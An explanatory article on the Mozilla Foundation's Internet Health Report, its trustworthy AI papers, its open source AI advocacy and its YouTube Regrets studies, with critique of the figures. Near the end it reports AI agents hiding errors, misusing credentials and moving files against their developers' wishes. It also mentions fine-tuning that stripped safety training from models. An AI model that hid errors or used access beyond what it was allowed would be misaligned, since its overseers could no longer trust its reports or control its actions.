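# The Mozilla Foundation's Internet Health Report and trustworthy AI reports

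## The Internet Health Report and its turn to AI

The Mozilla Foundation is a Californian non-profit that has promoted an open internet since 2003 through grants, research and public campaigns. It belongs to the wider Mozilla Project, a community that formed in 1998 around open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. The project's best-known program is Firefox, a web browser that has more than 200 million users according to Mozilla (2025). The Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company, makes Firefox, and the Foundation owned the Corporation directly for most of its history. In June 2026 a new non-profit, Mozilla.org, took over the Corporation, its sister companies and the Mozilla trademarks. According to Mozilla's wiki, the Foundation still appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and remains the group's grantmaker.

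From 2017 to 2022 the Foundation published the *Internet Health Report*, a free publication on whether the internet was getting better or worse for its users. Mozilla's page *Internet Health* describes a healthy internet as one in which privacy, openness and inclusion are the norm. Staff of the Foundation and the Corporation divided this idea into five issues: decentralization, openness, privacy and security, web literacy, and digital inclusion. The 2019 edition phrased these as questions, which Cheung (2019) lists for students in *In the News*: who controls the internet, how open it is, whether it is safe, who can succeed on it, and who is welcome.

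In the opening notes to its 2020 white paper on AI, Mozilla uses the term broadly, to cover everything from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning systems (programs that find patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand), as well as the people who maintain them. Mozilla shares the term "trustworthy AI" with a European expert group, and defines it as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Mark Surman, who led the Foundation when it adopted the term, gave a shorter version in Semafor's *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*. Agency means people can steer a system, for instance by telling YouTube to show them fewer violent videos. Accountability matters when a system does harm, such as making a biased decision about a loan or a job interview.

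### From prototype to annual report

The Foundation launched the report on 19 January 2017 as "version 0.1", and *Announcing the Internet Health Report* (2017) asked readers for comments. The prototype collected other people's research under the five issues, none of which was AI. According to VentureBeat's *Mozilla releases The Internet Health Report, an open source document*, it reported that 57.8% of the world's population could not afford broadband and that 18 countries had seen 51 deliberate internet shutdowns in the first ten months of 2016. MIT Technology Review's *The Internet Is Sick* also highlighted the shutdowns, along with the dominance of companies like Google.

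The first complete edition of the *Internet Health Report* came out in 2018, with about 50 articles in four languages. Mozilla writes in the history on the report's wiki page that the public was only beginning to notice how much power the large technology companies had gathered. Hundreds of people contributed to the report, and Mozilla called it "open source" in that sense. Its mission statement describes an "opinionated stance" based on research and evidence, and says that the report articulates Mozilla's voice and opinions.

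### Why Mozilla chose AI

In September 2018 the Foundation completed an evaluation of its programmes. It concluded that it needed a more specific goal than internet health, according to Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page. Staff drafted five to ten candidates, outside partners commented on them, and the executive team took a recommendation to the board that November. Surman names some of the alternatives: a more ethical advertising economy, action against online harassment, and resistance to the spread of biometrics, the identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. The team chose "better machine decision making", which it later renamed trustworthy AI. Mozilla set aside about 60% of its movement-building programmes' resources for the goal over the following years.

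Surman gave two main reasons in the spring of 2019. The first was that AI was the next wave of computing and would shape the internet, so anyone who cared about the internet's health had to care about AI. The second was that Mozilla's own technical work on AI, such as Common Voice, was modest. If Mozilla wanted to influence AI early, it would have to do so mostly through fellowships, campaigns and allies rather than by writing code.

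The team took another few months to settle on the goal. In April 2019 it narrowed the goal to consumer technology, which for Mozilla covers social media, search engines, smart home devices, ride-sharing apps, and lending and hiring software. By May it had four themes left: accountability, agency, rights and open source. By August, according to Mozilla's wiki, it had settled on agency and accountability. Open source was not one of the initial headline goals, but it later became central to Mozilla's case.

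Mozilla defended its consumer focus by arguing that new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them for graver purposes. It added that groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Amnesty International already monitored how states used AI. These are sensible reasons for dividing work among campaigners, but they do not show that AI was damaging the internet more than harassment or advertising was. Mozilla made a strategic choice after wide consultation, based partly on where an organisation like it could make a difference.

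### The report changes shape

The 2019 edition, published on 24 April, already showed the new interest in AI. Mozilla (2019) named pervasive AI bias, the abuse of biometrics and growing government censorship as the year's most disturbing trends, and counted the movement for more responsible AI among the hopeful ones. VentureBeat's *Mozilla highlights AI bias and addiction by design tech* (2019) identified the edition's three main subjects as injustice through AI, addictive design, and the power of cities to improve the internet. The education writer Stephen Downes found the report as much polemic as research. He agreed with its warning about a few companies dominating AI, but thought the warning did not belong in a "health report" and wished the report were "more evidence-based and less rhetorical".

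Later in the year Mozilla conceded part of this, though it drew a different conclusion. After interviewing dozens of readers and contributors, it wrote in *The next Internet Health Report will zoom in on solutions* (2019) that three editions had taught it how hard it was to "measure" the internet through a series of indicators. It said that many of people's biggest worries could not be reduced to numbers, and that the internet could be very different for different people in the same country. From then on the report's main purpose would be to show what people could do. The admission was candid, but the change took away a useful comparison. Fixed indicators, for all their faults, let readers see whether things have improved since last year, even when the answer is unwelcome to the publisher, and a collection of promising projects doesn't.

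The fourth edition is titled the *2020 Internet Health Report*, but the Foundation's website dates it to 11 January 2021 and Mozilla's wiki lists it under 2021. Mozilla's *2020 Internet Health Report* (2021) combined a slideshow of facts and figures with three articles, on racial justice, on data and labour in the gig economy, and on the transparency of companies and their algorithms. More than 100 contributors helped compile 100 healthy and 100 unhealthy moments from 2020. The report's overview page still listed the five issues in October 2021, so the move to AI was gradual.

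### The 2022 edition

On 18 July 2022 Mozilla released the fifth edition, the first to deal with only one subject, AI. It consisted of a season of Mozilla's podcast *IRL* and a web page of facts and figures. Mozilla wanted to reach people who build AI and people who make or influence AI policy. According to Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2022* (2022), more than 150 people gave input.

Bridget Todd hosted the podcast, which had five episodes and 19 guests from a dozen countries. One episode covered technology workers who refused to build tools for war and surveillance, including Laura Nolan, who left Google after the company asked for help with a military surveillance project. Another followed gig workers in Quito and elsewhere who are managed through an app. The other three covered maps and satellite images, election disinformation, and medicine. In the medicine episode, the engineer Avery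 Smith described building a system to detect cancer on Black skin. These topics went well beyond the consumer products that Mozilla had chosen to focus on in 2019.

Mozilla's press release *AI in Real Life* (2022) called the growing gap in power between those who benefit from AI and those whom it harms the top challenge for the health of the internet. That year's edition of the report covered only AI and did not compare the gap with shutdowns, censorship or the cost of getting online, so it could not establish that ranking. The claim is better read as a statement of Mozilla's priorities. The edition could still document the gap, and its web page, Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* (2022), served that purpose by arranging published research under four questions.

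#### Who has power?

Mozilla observed that the United States and China were far ahead of other countries in private investment in AI. It also wrote that more than half of the datasets that researchers used to test AI systems came from 12 elite institutions and technology companies in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong.

The figure comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* by Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), who counted something different: how often papers used benchmark datasets, the shared collections of examples on which researchers test and compare models. They took 1,933 datasets from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning research, and assigned each to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. They found 43,140 uses of the datasets in 26,535 other papers, and datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those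 uses.

Mozilla reported a share of dataset uses as a share of datasets, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a field has ten datasets, nine used in one paper each and the tenth used in eleven. The laboratory that made the tenth has produced 10% of the datasets but accounts for 55% of the uses.

The slip matters because it affects the choice of remedy. Mozilla called for more datasets that would make machine learning fairer and more diverse. But Koch and colleagues found that researchers were already making many new datasets. In the typical group of researchers working on one task, such as face recognition, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were made for that task. Researchers just used the new datasets less than the famous ones. Koch and colleagues therefore warn that encouraging people to make more datasets may not be enough, and they recommend substantial funding for dataset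 work at poorer institutions.

Mozilla's larger point still holds after the correction, because concentration was high and rising. It had passed 0.80 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that all institutions' datasets get equal use and 1 means that a single institution's datasets get all of it. However, the study relies on a catalogue that volunteers and software compiled, and it links datasets to institutions through one author's employer, which only roughly indicates who is responsible for a dataset.

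#### Who is accountable?

Under this heading Mozilla described how large technology companies earn money from AI and how little they disclose about it. It cited Ranking Digital Rights on the lack of transparency, and its own finding that YouTube's software had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers said they regretted watching. It also cited an Oxford Internet Institute inventory that counted 81 countries where social media was used for "computational propaganda" in 2020. The count shows how widespread the practice is, but it gives a state with one clumsy campaign the same weight as a state with a permanent propaganda staff, and it does not measure how much AI contributed.

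#### Is it fair?

Mozilla wrote that about 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, yet only 13% of the hours spent labelling and deleting misinformation in 2020 went to other countries. The source was a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of internal company documents. Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021) reports that employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and taking down false or misleading material, including 2.8 million hours on content from the United States. That leaves about 12.5% for other countries, which is consistent with Mozilla's figure.

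Another internal document supports it. According to News India Times' *How Facebook neglected the rest of the world*, a 2020 summary gave the United States 84% of one allocation for fighting misinformation and the "Rest of World" 16%, although Americans made up less than 10% of daily users. The imbalance therefore seems well supported, but its relevance to AI is less clear. Mozilla used the number to illustrate that platforms do not equip their automated moderation equally in all languages, whereas the documents recorded people's working time by country.

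Mozilla then turned to the people who prepare data for AI systems. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay for small tasks such as labelling images, researchers found that the median wage in 2021 was $2.83 an hour when they counted the unpaid work surrounding the paid tasks. Fernandez (2022) gives the same dollar amount but calls it an average in *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm*, an interview with the report's editor, Solana Larsen. This figure is perhaps the most closely related to AI of all the numbers in the compilation, since companies use labelled data to make AI, though people on the site also do other work.

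The estimate for surveillance cameras is weaker. Mozilla wrote that there were up to one billion in the world, or one for every eight people. Its source was a 2019 newspaper article whose headline described a world with a billion cameras as "just around the corner", so in 2022 Mozilla was presenting a forecast as a description of the present. Even under Mozilla's broad definition, a camera counts as AI only if software analyses what it records.

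#### What can be done?

The last part is more hopeful. Mozilla noted that large technology companies funded nearly half of the most influential machine learning papers, and asked for research from a broader range of people and institutions. It welcomed open source tools because they lower the cost of building AI, but warned that small developers could repeat the harms of large ones if they handled data the same way. It also wanted regulation. Larsen told Fernandez that AI needed to be responsible from the start, and pointed to working examples such as the Drivers Cooperative in New York, a ride-sharing app owned by its more than 5,000 drivers.

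### What the selection does to the figures

A compilation like this is useful because it brings together evidence from computer science, journalism and labour research that most readers would never find. It can show that disparities exist in moderation, in pay, and in whose datasets researchers use. Mozilla listed its sources, so readers can check each number.

The report is much less able to show how large the overall disparity is, or whether it is growing. The numbers measure different things in different years, and they include forecasts, such as a 2017 prediction by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers of how much AI would add to the world economy by 2030. Mozilla also gave no rule for choosing the figures. The editors looked for material to illustrate a thesis, which Larsen stated in the press release: centralized control over AI "doesn't work to the advantage of the majority of people".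 Even if every figure is accurate, the overall picture could be lopsided, and readers can't know what the editors found and left out.

Mozilla did include some facts that weakened its argument, such as the falling cost of training AI systems and researchers' growing interest in ethics. But of the figures examined above, the two it got wrong, on datasets and on cameras, were both more dramatic than their sources. Two cases are too few to prove a habit, but editors with a strong thesis are least likely to catch mistakes that support it.

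The edition is also old for a report on AI. It appeared four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investment in AI has since shifted. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*, whose 2022 edition Mozilla listed among its sources, put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. By this measure the United States has pulled far ahead of China, although private investment excludes government spending, which matters especially in China.

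Mozilla never published a sixth edition to update the 2022 figures. In January 2025 an editor of Mozilla's wiki rewrote the report's page to say that the report "has been discontinued". The page's edit history does not include a reason. The podcast continued for at least one more season.

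## The trustworthy AI papers and the case for open source

The *Internet Health Report* mostly gathered other people's findings, while Mozilla set out its own argument about AI in two papers. *Creating Trustworthy AI* (2020) described what was wrong with AI in consumer products and how a broad movement might change it. A 2024 update gave open source a much larger part in that plan.

### Creating Trustworthy AI

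Mozilla released a draft of its trustworthy AI paper in May 2020, after 18 months of conversations, research and experiments. It then held a consultation named after the "request for comments", the process internet engineers have used for decades to work out technical standards. Digital rights groups in Poland, civil rights activists in the United States and European policy makers all responded, and Mozilla gave racial justice more weight as a result. The final version appeared on 15 December, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020). Mozilla described it as "more like an action plan" than traditional research, so its reasoning is the main basis for judging it.

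The Mozilla Foundation listed seven challenges:

- monopoly and centralization
- data privacy and governance
- bias and discrimination
- accountability and transparency
- industry norms, meaning the habit of building quickly without questioning the values that go into a product
- exploitation of workers and the environment
- safety and security

The argument about monopoly is that a company with many users collects a lot of data, which improves its models. Better models make its products more attractive, so more people use them and supply more data. A newcomer starts with little data, builds weaker models and gives people few reasons to switch.

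Each link in the loop can be weak. Extra data helps less once a company has plenty, and people often stay with a service because their friends use it. The loop fits search engines and recommender systems (software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show) because these learn directly from what users click. It fits the next wave of AI less well. OpenAI had no mass consumer product before ChatGPT, and it trained its models largely on text from the public web. It needed computing power, and Microsoft paid for much of that. Mozilla's broader claim, that only a handful of technology giants had the resources to build AI, has therefore held up better than its claim about the loop.

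On bias, the paper calculates that a system counted as a success because it works for 99.99% of people would still fail 100,000 out of a billion users. This number doesn't demonstrate discrimination, because the failures could be random. But if they all fall on a minority of 10 million users, that group's failure rate is 1%, a hundred times the average, while the overall success rate is still 99.99%. Developers can only find such a difference by measuring errors for each group.

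Mozilla responded to the seven challenges with agency and accountability, the two principles it had settled on in 2019. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*, agency is proactive and guides design from the start, while accountability is defensive and is needed because some harm will always occur. A theory of change sets out how an organisation's actions should lead to the results it wants. Mozilla's had four levers, each with four signs of progress.

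| Lever | Signs of progress |
|---|---|
| Industry norms | Best practices change how the industry works; developers learn to think critically about AI and employers want them; diverse groups help design AI; investment in trustworthy AI grows |
| Products | New technologies and ways of governing data serve as building blocks; many products are transparent; entrepreneurs and investors support other business models; artists and journalists help people critique and imagine AI |
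| Consumer demand | Trustworthy products reach new markets; consumers think more critically about what they use; citizens hold companies accountable; civil society groups take up AI |
| Regulation | Governments develop the vision and capacity to regulate; authorities enforce existing laws more widely; regulators get the data they need; governments invest in trustworthy AI and buy it |

None of these signs has a starting value, a target or a date. Almost any year brings some new best practice or extra investment, so the list gives a direction but no way to tell whether the plan is working.

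Mozilla's plan included open source, but its boldest hopes were for data trusts and data cooperatives, in which people pool their data and decide together who may use it. The Mozilla Foundation wanted to fund these models and thought they could be as transformative over the next quarter century as open source software had been over the last.

The paper is limited to consumer technology, so it largely leaves out AI that armies, police forces or welfare offices use. It also treats safety as a problem of bad actors who exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks. None of its seven challenges is specifically about systems that do damage without an attacker, by pursuing their task in a way their makers didn't intend. The principle of accountability covers some of these cases, but only after a company's system has made people unsafe.

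### The 2024 update

*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir et al., 2024) revisited the four levers 15 months after ChatGPT's release. It mostly used examples and did not go through the sixteen signs one by one.

Mozilla was gloomy about industry norms, summing up its view as "The people that broke the internet are the ones building AI." It welcomed independent work such as the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after losing her job at Google, but noted that Google and Meta had cut spending on diversity in 2023. It counted hundreds of open models as progress on products, though none had reached the mainstream. On consumers, it cited surveys in which more than three quarters of people worried about misinformation from AI. Hollywood's writers and actors had also won limits on studios' use of AI through strikes. Yet most casual users still didn't ask whether a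 chatbot was trustworthy, and those who did had few alternatives. Mozilla thought governments were making progress on policy, but more slowly than the technology was advancing.

The larger change was in the remedy. Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla had "come to believe" that open source and broad market access were key to agency and accountability. Outsiders who can inspect a model can find its faults, which makes it easier to hold the developer to account. Small companies that can adapt an existing model don't have to train their own, so people have more products to choose from. Surman and colleagues conceded that open source doesn't make AI trustworthy by itself, and that corporate interests can capture it.

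How far this reasoning applies depends on what a developer releases. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company can then run the model on its own computers and adapt it, which helps competition. But the weights don't show which data the model learned from, so releasing them does less for accountability. Open source AI requires releasing more than the weights, though people disagree about how much more. The paper describes Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, as "open source", but acknowledges that the field had no agreed definition of the term.

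### The comparison with Microsoft

Both papers compare AI with the early web, when Microsoft used Windows to make its own browser dominant. According to the Mozilla Foundation, that dominance ended because regulators restrained Microsoft, open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and consumers switched to the new browsers. Mozilla's leaders still worry about this kind of dominance. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, quotes Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, warning that "a handful of closed-model companies" could control the browser, the search engine and the AI model together.

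The comparison explains well why a company that controls one layer of computing can gain control of the next, but it is much weaker on cost. Volunteers and a small staff could write a browser on ordinary computers. Training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of graphics processors at up to $30,000 each, according to Surman and colleagues. At that price, a thousand would cost $30 million, as much as Mozilla invested to create its AI company, Mozilla.ai.

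Open models have caught up most of the way with closed ones regardless, but their makers have little in common with early Mozilla. UC Today reports that Chinese-built models accounted for more than 60% of traffic among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mozilla attributes China's lead to deliberate industrial policy. Open models have so far succeeded mainly because large companies, some with state backing, decided to give them away, and those companies could stop doing so.

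The later history of browsers also complicates the comparison. Google's Chrome, whose code is mostly open source, took the dominant position Internet Explorer had lost. Firefox helped end one company's control, but open code didn't prevent another from leading the market. Open models could likewise thrive while a few companies own the products through which most people use them.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

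Surman and colleagues placed Mozilla among the "AI realists", between people who want no restrictions on AI and people who fear it will destroy humanity. They described realists as "cautiously optimistic" and focused on present harms such as bias, discrimination and job loss. They didn't dismiss catastrophic risks altogether, and expected openness to reduce them. But they complained that makers of closed models had cited "hypothetical catastrophic threats" as the most important issue for lawmakers and neglected existing harms.

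Mozilla had already taken this position in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 1,800 people signed its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement concedes that criminals can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but it says the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only path to safety. This claim is limited, because someone could agree with it, support openness for nearly all models, and still want to restrict the few most dangerous ones.

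People want such restrictions mainly because a company can't recall weights once others have downloaded them. If researchers find a dangerous ability a month later, every copy still has it. Users can also remove the safeguards. The reading list in the 2024 paper includes a study in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. In the next study on the list, researchers did the same to GPT-4, a closed model, which supports Mozilla's point that closed models are vulnerable too. But OpenAI runs GPT-4 on its own computers and can block a customer or close its fine-tuning service, while Meta has no such control over a copy on someone else's machine.

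Mozilla has also appealed to history, recalling in *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* that export controls on encryption in early web browsers turned out to be counterproductive. When the US government asked for views on open weights in 2024, Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in urging "great caution" over any limits on publishing them.

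Experience with software shows that having many people examine code can uncover flaws, but repairs work differently for AI models. People who run a web server want the latest fix because the flaw puts them at risk, while a person who misuses a model has every reason to keep the unsafe version. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* partly acknowledges this problem by accepting that national security agencies may need to reduce malicious use, with as little effect on open source as possible.

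The fact that an open model cannot be recalled is also part of its appeal. In mid-2026 the US government suspended access to Mythos, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. TechNews' *拒絕 AI 壟斷，中等強國組「開源聯盟」奪回全球科技主權* (2026) reports that Mozilla's president pointed to the unease this caused abroad and favoured an open source path led by middle powers such as Canada. Nobody in Washington can switch off a downloaded model, so foreign hospitals and criminals alike can depend on it.

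Later that month, the dispute reached American policy. After a security breach prompted calls for action, dozens of technology companies signed an open letter on 24 July against premature restrictions on open models, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

Events in 2026 also make the phrase "hypothetical catastrophic threats" look dated. In September, under a new disclosure framework, OpenAI began publishing cases of its AI agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In those cases, unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October, the company disclosed four more cases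 involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the catastrophic threat remains, strictly speaking, hypothetical. But AI agents have now been documented acting against their developers' wishes, which is what people worried about losing control of AI had warned about. This can happen without a bad actor, so the 2020 paper's definition of safety doesn't cover it. The delays support Mozilla's demand for outside scrutiny, but they don't show that releasing weights would have helped, since several of the cases involved models that were still in training or testing. When someone runs a downloaded model, there may also be no company able to notice an incident.

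Later events have given more support to Mozilla's emphasis on present harms. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have since brought similar suits. OpenAI denies liability. If the families are right, a closed model has seriously harmed ordinary consumers, much as Mozilla feared. An open model would not necessarily have been safer. The 2024 paper itself reports that Mistral 7B lacked content filters and gave users instructions for self-harm.

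Mozilla described present and future harms as competing for lawmakers' attention. That attention is limited, but some remedies, such as incident reporting and independent testing, address both kinds of harm. Mozilla was right that closed companies gain from rules that burden open competitors, but their motive doesn't determine whether the danger is real. Mozilla also has an interest in the debate, because it funds and builds open source AI.

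### Openness as a gradient

Some of this disagreement comes from treating "open" as a yes-or-no property. The Columbia Convening on Openness and AI took up this problem in 2024. Mozilla organised it with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, and more than 40 people who study AI, build it or work on policy took part. Their work led to a 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, François, Surman and their co-authors explain that definitions of open source software "do not easily translate to AI systems". A program consists mainly of code, whereas an AI model also depends on data, weights and documentation. Its developer can release each separately.

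Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* treats openness as a gradient, giving the example of a system with open weights and closed training data. Its framework also judges safety at the level of the whole system, including moderation tools and the setting where people use the model. This is sensible for a bank or a school that installs a model with its own filters. It doesn't answer the objection that open weights can't be recalled once released, because a malicious user also chooses the surrounding system and can leave the filters out.

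The framework deliberately does not name a correct level of openness. That makes it useful for describing models, but a lawmaker who wants to exempt open source AI from a rule still has to decide which models qualify. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, had set criteria in October 2024, according to its *State of the Source at ATO 2025*. Its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release code and weights, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

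### The State of Open Source AI

Mozilla launched a new recurring report, *The State of Open Source AI*, on 14 July 2026 and revised it on 15 September, with data up to 1 September. It has a set of indicators that readers can compare across editions, which the *Internet Health Report* had given up in 2019. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, described the new report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report mostly uses "open" to mean downloadable weights.

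In the September edition, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla also estimated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models it doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag implies that they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, for example 12 hours compared with about seven.

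Mozilla concluded that for tasks under eight hours, either an open or a closed model "does the job". That overstates their reliability, since a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its range. Closed models also kept clear leads in some areas. On professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

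These numbers go out of date quickly. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey cited the July edition's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents' work on a computer's command line. The best closed model scored 83.4% and the best open one 67.9%. By September, K3 had 88.3% and OpenAI's Sol 88.8%, though developers ran most such tests on their own models. Newer closed models have since appeared, so the three-point gap applies to 1 September 2026, not to the end of the year.

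The short lag is good for competition, but it also makes the argument over recall more important. If the lag persists, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available for anyone to download within about four months, so developers of safeguards would have roughly that long to prepare.

The report also draws on the research company SlashData's May 2026 survey of nearly 1,500 developers. It found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% only open models and 21% only closed ones. Because these groups add up to 100%, the percentages describe only developers who already use AI models. Mozilla reported that 51% had put open models into production, where customers or staff use them, compared with 63% for closed models.

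Mozilla blames the 12-point difference on poor tools, not capability or budget. The survey partly supports this. Only 17% of respondents complained that open models performed too poorly, and larger companies, which have more money, were hardly more likely to put them into production. But the most common complaint, at 27%, was the high cost of infrastructure or computing. The survey shows which problems developers name but can't establish which of them causes the difference.

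The most important finding for Mozilla's original case is that none of the 16 notable open models it examined in August 2026 came with the information about training data that the Open Source AI Definition requires. Beside this result, Mozilla's web page confusingly labels a list of ten points "the OSI definition". These are the Open Source Initiative's older rules for software, which don't mention training data.

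The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the initiative approves, but that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open source AI. Outsiders can run and adapt these models but can't fully check what went into them. Some other releases are more complete. Krikorian opens the September edition with several projects, including a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

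## Mozilla's own studies of YouTube, consumer products and training data

Outsiders struggle to check recommender systems, much as they struggle to check AI models, because the companies keep the evidence private. YouTube has records of what it recommended to each viewer and what they watched next, but it publishes little of this. At a US Senate hearing in April 2021, its representative would not commit to releasing the number of times YouTube recommends a given video. Researchers without these records can simulate viewers or ask real ones for help.

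Mozilla asked real YouTube users to donate their data. In data donation, people share records of their own use of a platform, either by downloading their history and passing it on or by installing software that records what they see. As Mozilla pointed out, this let it study YouTube without the company's cooperation. However, the data only covers people who choose to take part, and paying them can tempt some to submit the same data more than once. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) reports 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations in a project that paid TikTok users for their data. Mozilla relied on unpaid volunteers, which removes that temptation but favours people who already care about the subject.

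### YouTube Regrets

In 2019 Mozilla published 28 people's stories of bad experiences with YouTube's recommendations. It then built RegretsReporter, a browser extension for Firefox and Chrome, to collect such cases systematically. Volunteers who regretted watching a video could click an icon and fill in a form. The extension sent Mozilla a record of how they had reached the video and, if they agreed, which pages they had visited just before. It also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones.

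According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. So more than 95% of the volunteers reported nothing.

Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people would describe bad experiences in their own terms. To see how many reports went beyond personal taste, 41 research assistants from the University of Exeter judged about a third of the reported videos against YouTube's Community Guidelines. They concluded that 12.2% of these videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended, and about a third of that group was misinformation. The assistants weren't experts on misinformation and used their own judgement, but they found the other videos acceptable, which suggests that a regret mostly shows that somebody disliked a video.

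Mozilla's best-known finding, which it reused in the 2022 *Internet Health Report*, is that 71% of the regretted videos came from recommendations. On its own, this figure doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others. Mozilla's report also cites a YouTube executive who said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of watch time. If regrets were spread evenly over people's viewing, about 70% of them would come from recommendations.

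Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla described the rate for recommended videos as 40% higher, but its published figures make it about 45% higher, and rounding can't explain the difference. The gap is still small in absolute terms, at about one extra regret for every 2,300 recommended videos.

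The higher rate of reports for recommended videos than for videos found by searching also has explanations other than bad recommendations. People who search have chosen a subject and know roughly what to expect. The volunteers had installed a tool for investigating YouTube's recommendations, so they may have been quicker to report a recommended video than an equally bad one from a search. YouTube's software also ranks search results, so Mozilla was comparing two uses of algorithms.

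Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* web page gives 11.0 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 elsewhere, about 60% higher. The 95% confidence intervals, 10.4 to 11.7 and 16.8 to 18.3, are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the intervals don't account for differences between countries in who installs a Mozilla extension or how readily they complain. Country is also a rough substitute for language, since a volunteer in Berlin may watch mostly English videos.

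Of the videos that the assistants judged unacceptable, 36% of those in languages other than English were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English. This fits Mozilla's suspicion that YouTube enforced its rules less well outside English. However, the assistants rejected only about 140 videos in total, so both percentages are based on small numbers.

Mozilla tried to validate its idea of a regret by comparing its rate of 13.9 regrets per 10,000 videos watched with YouTube's own estimate that about 17 in every 10,000 views go to videos that break its rules. Mozilla was somewhat reassured that its rate was no higher. But its rate counts any video that volunteers reported regretting, whether or not the video broke YouTube's rules. If the assistants' 12.2% holds for recommended videos, volunteers flagged fewer than two unacceptable videos in every 10,000 they watched. Either they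 came across far fewer rule-breaking videos than the average viewer, or they didn't report most of them.

The study's evidence is stronger when it only has to show that something happens at all. By June 2021, 189 of the regretted recommendations had disappeared from YouTube. YouTube gave no reason in nearly 40% of the cases, and uploaders sometimes delete their own videos. But YouTube had removed several for breaking its rules, which shows that it had recommended videos it later judged unacceptable. A few cases are enough to show this, however unusual the volunteers were.

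### Does This Button Work?

Some volunteers complained that YouTube kept showing them videos they had already rejected. Mozilla tested this in a randomized experiment, and its researchers Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky published the results in September 2022.

A new version of RegretsReporter added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned participants to six groups. In each of four groups, the button sent YouTube a different message: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the person's watch history. In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing. The sixth group didn't see the button, which let Mozilla test whether an easier way to give feedback led people to give more of it.

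Participants were randomly assigned their buttons, so the groups should have been alike in their tastes and in their irritation with YouTube. Any difference in the videos YouTube then recommended to them was probably due to the buttons. The 2021 study did not include such a comparison.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each on average. Mozilla paired every rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged how similar the videos were in 44,434 pairs, and Mozilla used their answers to train a model that estimated the similarity of the rest, about 163 million pairs.

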